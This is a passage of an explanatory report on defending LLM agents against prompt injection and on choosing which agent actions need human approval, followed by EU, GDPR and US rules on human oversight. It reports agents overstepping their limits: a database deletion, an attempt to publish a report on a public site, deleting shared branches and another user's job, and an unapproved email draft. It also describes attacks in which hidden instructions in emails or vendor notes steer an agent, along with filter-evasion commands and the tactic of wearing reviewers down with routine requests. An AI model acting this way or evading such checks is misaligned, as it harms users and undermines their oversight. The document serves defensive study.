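| Basic agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
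| Basic agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so they knew in advance where attacks would come from. The zeros show that the checks work when the labels are right. A shop has to guess the labels, and it might trust a delivery note because the note is stored in its own database.

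Hiding data recovered much of the usefulness that the basic agent lost to policy checks, except in travel, where many tools could safely run on untrusted data anyway. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Better models won't fix every failure, because several banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. An agent that acts on customers' emails has the same problem.

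### Successors to CaMeL and FIDES

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons make these defences look worse than they are. The benchmark lets an undefended agent act without asking, while many real products ask a person before every consequential action. An agent that tracks labels has to ask only when an action fails a policy check.

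Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the planning model information about the labels and policies, so the model can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. Prudentia can also prompt a person to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the person answers one question instead of ten.

On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced the number of interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. No people took part in the evaluation; the researchers counted the actions that would need approval in successful runs and assumed a person would approve them all. Each answer also matters more when a person vouches for data, because if they overlook a hidden instruction in an email, they clear it for every later step.

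CaMeLoT, the system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks CaMeL's program before it runs. Suppose the shop requires approval for refunds over $50, and the planning model leaves out that step. CaMeL would detect the omission only at the refund, after running all the earlier steps. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of its possible states and searches every path for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it sends a description of the path to the planning model, which tries to repair the program.

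CaMeLoT also allows rules about a whole task, such as "every refund must eventually lead to a confirmation email", which CaMeL can't naturally express because it checks one call at a time. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the search finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. Rules that depend on actual values, such as the amount on an order, can still be checked only when the program runs.

### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

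Developers can get some of this protection without tracking labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger a consequential action. Each makes the agent somewhat less useful.

| Pattern | How the shop could use it | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
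| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that aren't on the list, and any reaction to a result |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the sequence of tool calls before it reads the email | Changes of plan, such as offering a replacement when the email asks for one |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each email and returns a category, and the software counts them | Details that don't fit a category, and connections between emails |
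| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads the email | Plans that depend on the email's wording |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps nobody can foresee |
| Context minimisation | The software turns a question into a database query and removes the question before the model writes the answer | Details of the question that would have improved the answer |

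None of the patterns guarantees a correct result. An email can still supply the wrong order number to a fixed plan or lead the model in an action selector to pick the wrong action. The patterns limit what an attacker can make the agent do, so a short list of harmless actions protects the shop better than a long list that includes refunds.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test for a whole agent. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties:

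- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval.

The support agent has all three. It can't do its work without reading customers' emails, and it can't check a claim without the orders database. If it can only draft refunds, an employee has to send each one. Under the rule, the shop therefore loses some of the automation it wanted.

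The rule is easy to apply because it leaves out detail, but that also makes it imprecise. It treats an agent that can refund $5 the same as one that can refund $4,000. An agent that reads emails and issues refunds but has no access to private data would pass the rule and could still give away money.

### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

Checking each call separately can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". A vendor's note contains a hidden instruction, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send the file to the auditor.

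The user allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The request is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. The researchers call this a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local violation, which is visible in the request itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient.

Their system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, has a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and ignores the agent's own description of them. When the agent writes a file, the file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it:

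```text
ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ ... ∪ ancestry(input k)
```

Knowing that a file came from the raw rows wouldn't settle the invoice case, because the permitted totals come from them too. The monitor also considers how the agent produced the file and checks whether sending it would violate the user's restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

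In a test at 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction, the monitor detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. The cumulative rate fell to 60.0% without the links between files and to 20.0% without any memory of earlier steps. On 120 matching harmless actions, the monitor raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

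The monitor can also act as a gate that blocks both violations and unknowns. With an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, this cut malicious runs that ended in an unsafe effect from 52 to 6 out of 120. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks with the gate, compared with 104 without it. A second agent, based on Qwen3 8B, showed similar changes.

These results are promising, but the test was small. The 120 violations are scripted variants of 24 scenarios, and both agents used small models. Detection of cumulative violations fell to 75.0% against attacks designed to get around the monitor, and to 63.8% when part of the record was missing. With an incomplete record, the gate also stopped many harmless tasks because it blocked every unknown. A shop whose agent uses several outside services may often have this problem, since it can't see what each service does with a file. The record also feeds an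 approval screen, which the researchers tested with 80 people.

### Mistakes made from trusted data

All these systems act on where data came from or what the user prohibited, so they can't recognise a harmful decision that the model makes from trusted data and that breaks no stated rule. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models misread users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when every input is trustworthy. If an employee types "refund the kettle in order 4417" and the model adds two zeros to the amount, all the data is still labelled trusted. Comparing the refund with the order total would catch the error.

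The PocketOS deletion probably involved no text from an outsider, since no account of it mentions any. If the company had labelled its own files as trusted, including the one with the token, an integrity check would have allowed `volumeDelete`.

In one FIDES experiment, a banking task asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions because outsiders can write them, but left the trusted amounts and dates visible. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the description. The policy allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision. The benchmark counted the task as a success, but the agent might also have changed the password after a large, legitimate purchase.

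## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

If that password change had required approval, a reviewer could have read the transaction's description first. But people can't check everything an agent does, so a company has to decide which actions should trigger an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or deny one action before it runs.

### The usual criteria

Five criteria come up repeatedly in guidance for developers and in research on permissions:

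| Criterion | Less need for approval | More need for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Changing an order's status | Emailing a customer |
| Size of the possible loss | A $5 refund | A $4,000 refund |
| Effect on other people | Saving a draft reply | Cancelling a colleague's scheduled task |
| Data sensitivity | Reading a product description | Reading customers' home addresses |
| Clarity of authorisation | An employee names the order and the amount | An employee writes "sort out the kettle complaints" |

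The most common criterion for requiring approval is whether an action can be reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, such as sending an email or buying something. IMDA, Singapore's media and communications authority, asks companies to require approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. OpenAI's guide for developers gives large refunds as an example of a decision to hand to a person, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*.

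*The Hitchhiker's Guide* treats reading files and searching the web as reversible, so these generally need no approval. This rule is too lenient when a file holds a secret that the agent could disclose. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, avoids this problem by labelling what a tool does separately from the data it accesses. Reading a bank record, for example, is labelled both as a read and as access to financial data.

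Some actions cause no immediate loss but make later losses more likely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes default rules that block an agent from turning off logging or changing its own permissions. In auto mode, an automated reviewer, instead of the user, checks Claude Code's actions.

Severity and authorisation need separate scores, because a user may knowingly ask for something destructive. Anthropic graded flagged sessions for *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) on one scale from 0 to 10 for harm and another for how explicitly the user had requested the action. On the harm scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

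The company should apply these criteria before the agent starts work. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that policy should tie "high impact" to specific tools, because a model would otherwise have to infer it from the wording of a request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* also suggests that an agent ask when its confidence in its interpretation of the user's intent is low. This can add useful questions, but high confidence is a poor reason to skip one, since a model can be confident and wrong.

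### Deny, allow, ask

Companies usually turn the criteria into rules that sort actions into three groups. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that first blocks anything on a deny list, then runs anything on an allow list, and sends the rest to a person. A new tool therefore triggers approval prompts until somebody adds it to one of the lists.

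Products differ in what they do when an action matches more than one rule. The shop might write these three:

```text
deny    change_refund_limit
allow   issue_refund    if the amount is $50 or less
ask     issue_refund    if the account is under 30 days old
```

A customer with a week-old account who wants $38 back matches both the second and third rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so it would ask for approval. Codex would ask too, since OpenAI's *Rules* gives priority to the most restrictive match. But Docker's agent software checks allow rules before ask rules, so the refund would go through without approval. A developer who copied the rules from one product to another could lose the check on new accounts without seeing an error message.

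Deny rules protect against a reviewer's mistakes as well as the agent's, because no prompt appears for anyone to approve. Anthropic's auto mode blocks sending code or secrets to outsiders outright, so users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. But deny rules are inflexible. If a Claude Code user denies every command for Amazon's cloud service, the rule also blocks a harmless command that lists stored files, and an allow rule can't make an exception.

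Allow lists tend to grow too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered anything run with Python or Node.js, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

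### When a review pays for itself

Reviews prevent some losses, but they take time and sometimes block harmless actions. On average, a review is worth its cost when:

```text
p · d · L  >  c + (1 − p) · f · B
```

- `p` is the chance that the action is harmful.
- `d` is the detection rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer blocks.
- `L` is the average loss when a harmful action goes through.
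- `c` is the cost of one review.
- `f` is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks.
- `B` is the benefit the company forgoes when the reviewer blocks a harmless action.

Without review, the expected loss from an action is `p · L`. A reviewer who catches a share `d` of harmful actions prevents that share of the loss. The right-hand side is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of false alarms.

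Suppose an agent changes records in a live database. One change in 5,000 is harmful, and a harmful change costs $50,000 on average. An employee whose time costs $60 an hour reviews each change in 45 seconds, at a cost of $0.75. The employee catches half of the harmful changes and never blocks a harmless one. These numbers are all illustrative.

```text
p · L      =  1/5,000 × $50,000  =  $10.00
p · d · L  =  0.5 × $10.00       =   $5.00
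c          =                         $0.75
```

Each review saves $5 on average and costs $0.75, so the company gains $4.25. The review breaks even at a detection rate of 0.075, because 0.075 × $10 is $0.75. Paid testers in a study for Anthropic caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the same review could save money early in a session and lose money later.

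False alarms raise the detection rate at which review breaks even. If the employee wrongly blocked 5% of harmless changes, and each blocked change was worth $20, each review would cost about $1 more and the break-even detection rate would rise to 0.175.

The rule also gives the shop a starting point for its refund threshold. If one refund in 50 is unwarranted and employees catch half of those, a $0.75 review saves more than it costs on refunds above $75. The shop's $50 threshold would be slightly cautious by this measure. But `p` can change once the threshold is in place, because fraudsters who discover it will ask for refunds just under $50.

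The average expected harm shouldn't decide every case. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also weighs the benefits of acting or asking against interruptions, questions, errors and lost privacy. However, it rules out any action on outside systems when the user's authorisation is unknown, even if the benefits are greater. The agent can still ask for permission. The shop needs a similar limit, because a small expected harm doesn't justify sending one customer's address to another.

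The formula also treats each action separately, although an early mistake can spoil later steps. The user then has to find and correct the mistake and have the agent redo the work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and Gupta, 2025) presents a model that places confirmations where they minimise the expected time for all of this. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate confirmations to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The study measured time, so it supports earlier checks more strongly for repairable mistakes than for irreversible ones.

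### Why rare losses are hard to price

A company can work out `c` by timing reviews, but it may have almost no data on `p`. If it has recorded 5,000 database changes and none were harmful, the true rate of harmful changes could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000 (the 95% confidence limit). It could also be 1 in 50,000. In the example above, the review would save $15 on average at the higher rate but only $0.50 at the lower one, which is less than the review costs.

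Even a large developer like Anthropic had only 52 examples of agents going too far in real sessions when it tested auto mode's reviewer. Anthropic explains that such examples are rare because an agent has to attempt something dangerous and somebody has to capture and label the attempt. Like the public accident reports, these examples can't show how often agents go too far.

The loss is just as difficult to estimate, because a few extreme cases can determine the average. Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful changes cost $500 each and the remaining one costs $5 million. The average is about $50,000, but a company that had seen only the ordinary cases would estimate $500. With that estimate, the review would appear to save five cents. The loss can be unclear even after an accident. At PocketOS, months of data seemed lost until Railway restored them.

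A company can deal with some of this uncertainty by trying a range of values. If the review is worth its cost at both the lowest and the highest plausible figures, the exact value doesn't matter. If a single loss could close the business, the average is the wrong measure, because savings from thousands of skipped reviews would not bring the business back.

### Where fixed lists fail

Most allow and deny lists name a tool or the beginning of a command, but the harm an action can do often depends on details that come later.

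The command `find`, for example, lists files, but it deletes them if the agent adds `-delete`. Claude Code asks for approval in this case even if the user has allowed `find` in general, but it can't anticipate every variation. Anthropic's documentation warns that a rule against commands beginning with `git push` misses `git -C . push`, which does the same thing, and that such rules are not a security boundary. OpenClaw's command filter had similar gaps. The refund tool has the same problem even without unusual syntax, because the same function can refund $5 or $4,000.

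An agent can hide a command that deletes the whole disk by joining it to a harmless one. To catch this, Codex splits simple combinations of commands and checks each part. If a script uses variables, wildcards or other advanced features, Codex applies its rules to the script as a whole.

Whether an action needs approval also depends on its destination. Pushing code to the team's own repository (a shared store of files and their history) is routine, but pushing the same code to a public repository leaks it. Auto mode now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A rule that allowed the agent to upload the report without specifying where would have permitted both actions.

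The same command on the same target can be safe or destructive depending on the target's current state. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes, so it does no damage when there are none. Auto mode's reviewer therefore receives the repository's current status before it evaluates the command.

Checking each action separately against a list also misses totals. Eighty refunds of $50 add up to the price of the $4,000 laptop, yet each one is within the shop's threshold. As with the invoice rows that reached an auditor through several permitted steps, the software has to keep track of earlier actions. The shop's refund limits count earlier refunds only within one day. The shop could also keep a longer running total and have an employee review a customer's next refund once that customer's refunds over the previous month exceed $50.

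### When the request is ambiguous

A user at Anthropic asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A Git branch is a separate line of work that can have copies on both the user's computer and a server shared with colleagues. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the server that matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only the local copies.

In another case, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. In both cases the user had authorised some action, so a rule that only checks whether the user made a request would have allowed the deletion.

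An approval prompt helps only if it exposes a misunderstanding of the request. "Delete old branches?" repeats the ambiguous request, while a prompt that lists the branches and shows that colleagues share them gives the user a chance to notice the mistake. *Designing for Doubt* likewise recommends that the agent state the exact action and what it will change, rather than ask "Are you sure?"

Some requests are too incomplete to send for approval. If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent may not know which Sarah, how much or why. *Designing for Doubt* says the agent can't make a valid call yet and should ask for the missing details. If the agent instead guessed which Sarah and how much, then asked for approval, a busy manager might check the amount and overlook the surname.

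Earlier consent can also be misleading. Anthropic found that when auto mode's reviewer let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed set of code changes) hasn't authorised a force-push, which can overwrite shared history, even if they approved a similar action an hour earlier. Auto mode's instructions therefore treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

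### Labelling tools by what they do

Users may find it easier to write rules about consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, than about thousands of tool names. The software then has to work out which tools have which consequences. Yan tested this in August 2026 with a language model that read each tool's name, description and input format.

Three people independently labelled 120 tools from MCP servers, using the same information. They labelled the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and whether the tool affected anything beyond the user's own environment. They largely agreed, with scores of 0.88 for action type and 0.89 for the other two labels, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

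Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. The model gave exactly the same set of action labels as the people for 69.0% of the tools. It got the main label right for 90.0%, but this score ignores missing or extra secondary labels. For example, the model could be marked correct on a tool that mainly searches customer records even if it missed that the tool can also delete them.

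Yan also simulated a user who forbids one type of action:

| Handling of uncertain labels | Forbidden tools that could run without review | Other tools stopped or sent to the user unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the model's label anyway | 14% | 4% |
| Ask the user when confidence is low | 11% | 7% |

Asking helped only a little because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. It was also inconsistent on difficult tools. When Yan had it label ten of them ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs, while ten clear tools always received the same ones. The test deliberately included many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rates for everyday tools may be lower. But it left out descriptions written to deceive, and even a tool with an honest-looking description can have a dangerous implementation, as with the bytebot tool that passed a file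 location to a shell. Yan concludes that the labels are not reliable enough to be a security boundary on their own.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model judge 125 coding actions as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. Agreement was only 0.52, and the pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe while the cautious one called 45 safe. The comparison with Yan's annotators is rough because these reviewers were simulated and judged a different set of actions. Still, the results suggest that people could agree on what a tool does and set different rules for when it should run.

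### What permission systems let users decide

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that use individual users' permissions to limit what an agent can do. The proposals mostly aim for little user effort, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but none fully achieves all three.

Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others adjust their rules whenever a user allows or denies an action, and users can't prevent or reverse this. With either of these two, an employee who approves one $200 refund during a product recall could change how the agent treats later refunds.

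Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval before every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve these actions in advance. They also found no way to set permissions in its agent mode, which controls a remote browser.

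The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. A draft is harmless by most of the criteria above, so skipping the prompt may have been reasonable. But the user had chosen to require approval, and could prevent unapproved drafts only by blocking the tool.

The researchers couldn't inspect the products' internal rules, and the products change quickly. Anthropic, for example, made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users that August.

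Michael and Roesner point out that a customer-service agent serves people with conflicting goals, so no single user's wishes can determine what it may do. In the shop's case, a customer who replies "yes, please go ahead" has confirmed that she wants the money, but only an employee can approve the refund.

### Asking about more, or about less

Broad review sends most actions to a person, and narrow review sends only those that match a short list. Suppose the shop issues 1,000 refunds a day averaging $38, with the same illustrative rates as before. Reviewing all of them would take 12.5 hours and cost $750, but would save only $380 by catching half of the 20 unwarranted refunds. If 30 refunds exceed $50, reviewing only those would take less than 25 minutes.

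Reviewing more actions can also make each review less reliable. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews and then becomes steadily less so. When that decline began after 25 reviews, sending all 125 actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence that they do, and Turan labelled the actions himself. But if reviewers do tire, asking them about harmless actions can make them more likely to miss a dangerous one later in the queue.

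An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful request among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, 40% of such attacks succeeded with 50 routine actions when the system asked a person to approve most of them. When it asked about only a quarter, none succeeded until the attacker had added about 100 routine actions. A fraudster could try this on the shop by submitting dozens of small claims that need approval before asking for the laptop refund.

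Narrow review avoids much of this but misses dangerous cases that nobody thought to list, such as the Prisma comparison. Turan's figures show how hard it is to choose which actions need approval. He treated letting through the worst actions as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary prompt, and at that ratio the best policy with a perfect reviewer was to ask about almost everything. A lower ratio would have favoured fewer prompts.

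Letting users choose which actions need approval may not reduce prompts as much as expected. Yan had 35 people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before supervising a simulated assistant. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They still saw an average of 10.9 prompts for 18 actions, even though five of the actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically.

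The shop could reduce prompts more safely by making more actions reversible, for instance with its one-hour refund queue, than by adding exceptions to its allow list. It could also have an employee check 20 randomly chosen refunds below the threshold each day. These checks would cost more than they save directly, but after 50 working days they would cover 1,000 refunds that the shop's rules normally let through. If the employee investigates them properly instead of only clicking "approve", the shop will have its own estimate of `p`.

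## Uses the law treats as high-risk

Suppose the shop receives 500 applications for a warehouse job, and a manager has an agent rank the candidates. The agent opens some files and writes a list, and neither action would need approval under most of the criteria developers use. But European law treats ranking job candidates as a high-risk use, unlike refunding a $4,000 laptop.

Lawmakers mostly classify AI systems by what people use them for, whereas engineers mostly look at what an action can change. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed example of the legal approach. It bans a few practices and sets extensive requirements for high-risk systems, but few for most other software.

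### What is on the EU's list

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. The first applies when the system is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. Some medical devices fall into this group.

The second way depends on a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, which National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* groups into eight areas:

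| Area | One of the listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising people's emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Acting as a safety component in the electricity supply |
| Education | Deciding who gets a place at a school |
| Employment | Filtering job applications and evaluating candidates |
| Essential services | Assessing whether a person is creditworthy |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
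| Migration and borders | Helping officials examine asylum applications |
| Justice and elections | Helping a judge apply the law to the facts |

A system isn't high-risk just because it is used in one of these areas. A chatbot that tells employees how many days of leave they have left concerns employment, but that isn't one of the listed uses.

The refund agent isn't on the list either, even if its payments key has no cap. It could become high-risk if the shop also used it to assess whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. That assessment might involve less money than the laptop refund, but it would affect a person's access to credit.

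Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A provider has to manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and design the system for human oversight. The deployer, the company that uses the system, has fewer duties. A company that builds a high-risk system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

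### Exceptions for minor tasks

A system used for a listed purpose isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, one way to meet this test is to have no material influence on the outcome of a decision. The exception is available if the system does any of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into one format.
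- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. The Act's preamble gives the example of checking whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating an application before a recruiter evaluates it.

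None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data-protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Predicting which applicant will be the best employee is profiling, even if a recruiter makes the final choice, but copying a phone number from a CV into a form is not.

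Providers decide whether they qualify for an exception. They have to document their reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and show the documentation to the authorities on request. In 2026, lawmakers kept the registration requirement but removed two items from the form, including a short summary of the provider's reasons. The public can therefore see which exception a provider claims, but has to rely on the authorities to examine the provider's reasons.

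### New dates and unfinished guidelines

The high-risk rules were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. On 8 July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety route.

The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. A system used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The list in Annex III, its exceptions and the article on human oversight are unchanged.

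A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A vendor of applicant-ranking software therefore has a reason to release its product before December 2027 and then change it as little as possible. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

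The delay came partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

The European Commission's guidance on what counts as high-risk is late too. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final guidelines won't be binding, but market authorities will probably start from them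 when they interpret Article 6.

### What human oversight has to make possible

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. As the text in *Article 14* and a summary by the law firm DLA Piper set out, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

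- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

A separate article requires deployers to give this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior recruiter who notices a bad ranking but isn't allowed to change it would not meet that standard.

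Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output before it takes effect. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate.

For most systems, a provider could comply by supplying clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and an effective way to override the ranking. The article doesn't specify how often reviewers must catch errors, and a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still be affected by it.

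Being able to stop a system helps less when the harm is quick. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so someone watching the agent would have had little chance to interrupt it. Stopping an applicant-ranking tool prevents further rankings, but somebody still has to find the applicants it has already rejected and reconsider them.

### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to some of the same systems. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view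 and contest the result.

Refusing someone a job or a loan is significant enough to fall under Article 22. Refusing a $38 refund probably isn't.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited a loophole that the word "solely" seems to give companies, which is to have an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends. The case, C-634/21, concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA.

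A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to disclose how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Counting only the lender's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could call its score mere preparation, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it.

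The Court of Justice didn't say how strong the influence has to be. It didn't need to settle closer cases because, according to the German court that referred this one, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was low.

The reasoning might apply to hiring, as with the shop's 500 applicants. If the manager reads only the top 20 applications, the ranking has effectively rejected the other 480, even if she signs every letter. If she reads all 500 and treats the ranking as one consideration among several, the decision is more plausibly hers.

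The shop could check how often her choices differ from the ranking. If they never do, she may be approving it automatically, or she may be reading carefully and agreeing with it. The shop would learn more by having her assess a sample of applications before she sees their rank. European data-protection authorities advise that review be meaningful and done by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so the shop also needs to give her enough time and information to disagree.

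In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. This would make the contract exception easier to use. The proposal is separate from the Omnibus on AI, which didn't amend the GDPR.

Meaningful review by a person can take a hiring decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. A tool used to rank the candidates is still high-risk under the AI Act, which requires a human reviewer as one of the safeguards.

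### California and Colorado

California adopted a law in September 2026 on firing decisions made by AI alone. Any rule about AI-only decisions raises the same question for companies as the word "solely" in Article 22, namely how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer counts as made by AI alone.

The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions, which also cover hiring and firing, define what counts as human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Companies that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

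A firing is a distinct event, so a company can require approval for it more easily than for a gradual influence on someone's career. For example, a company could set its personnel software to end a contract only after a manager confirms. Under the privacy regulator's standard, though, clicking "confirm" after looking only at the software's recommendation would not count as human involvement.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as employment, housing, lending or health care. Because of the "substantial factor" wording, a company couldn't avoid the law just by having a person make the final decision. The legislature later postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026, and efforts to replace the law continued that year. The 2024 text is still a clear example of classifying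 systems by purpose, but it is no longer a reliable guide to what employers in Colorado have to do.

### Three systems, classified twice

The legal and engineering approaches give different answers for each of these systems:

| System | Under the EU's AI Act | By what its actions can change |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that ranks job applicants | High-risk | Low risk: it reads files and writes a list |
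| A general agent that staff begin to use for ranking applicants | Probably high-risk once its purpose changes | The same risk as before |
| A coding agent that can erase a production database | Usually not high-risk | High risk: the deletion may be permanent |

The ranking tool is the easiest to classify under the Act because the European Commission's *Employment* page gives an "automated job matching and ranking tool" as an example of a listed use. The Commission also says that a system that recommends candidates to employers can't use the exceptions, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates are referred. This rejects an argument similar to one a vendor might make, that the ranking tool only does preparatory work for a recruiter. A tool that predicts how well applicants will perform also profiles them, which rules out the exceptions in any case.

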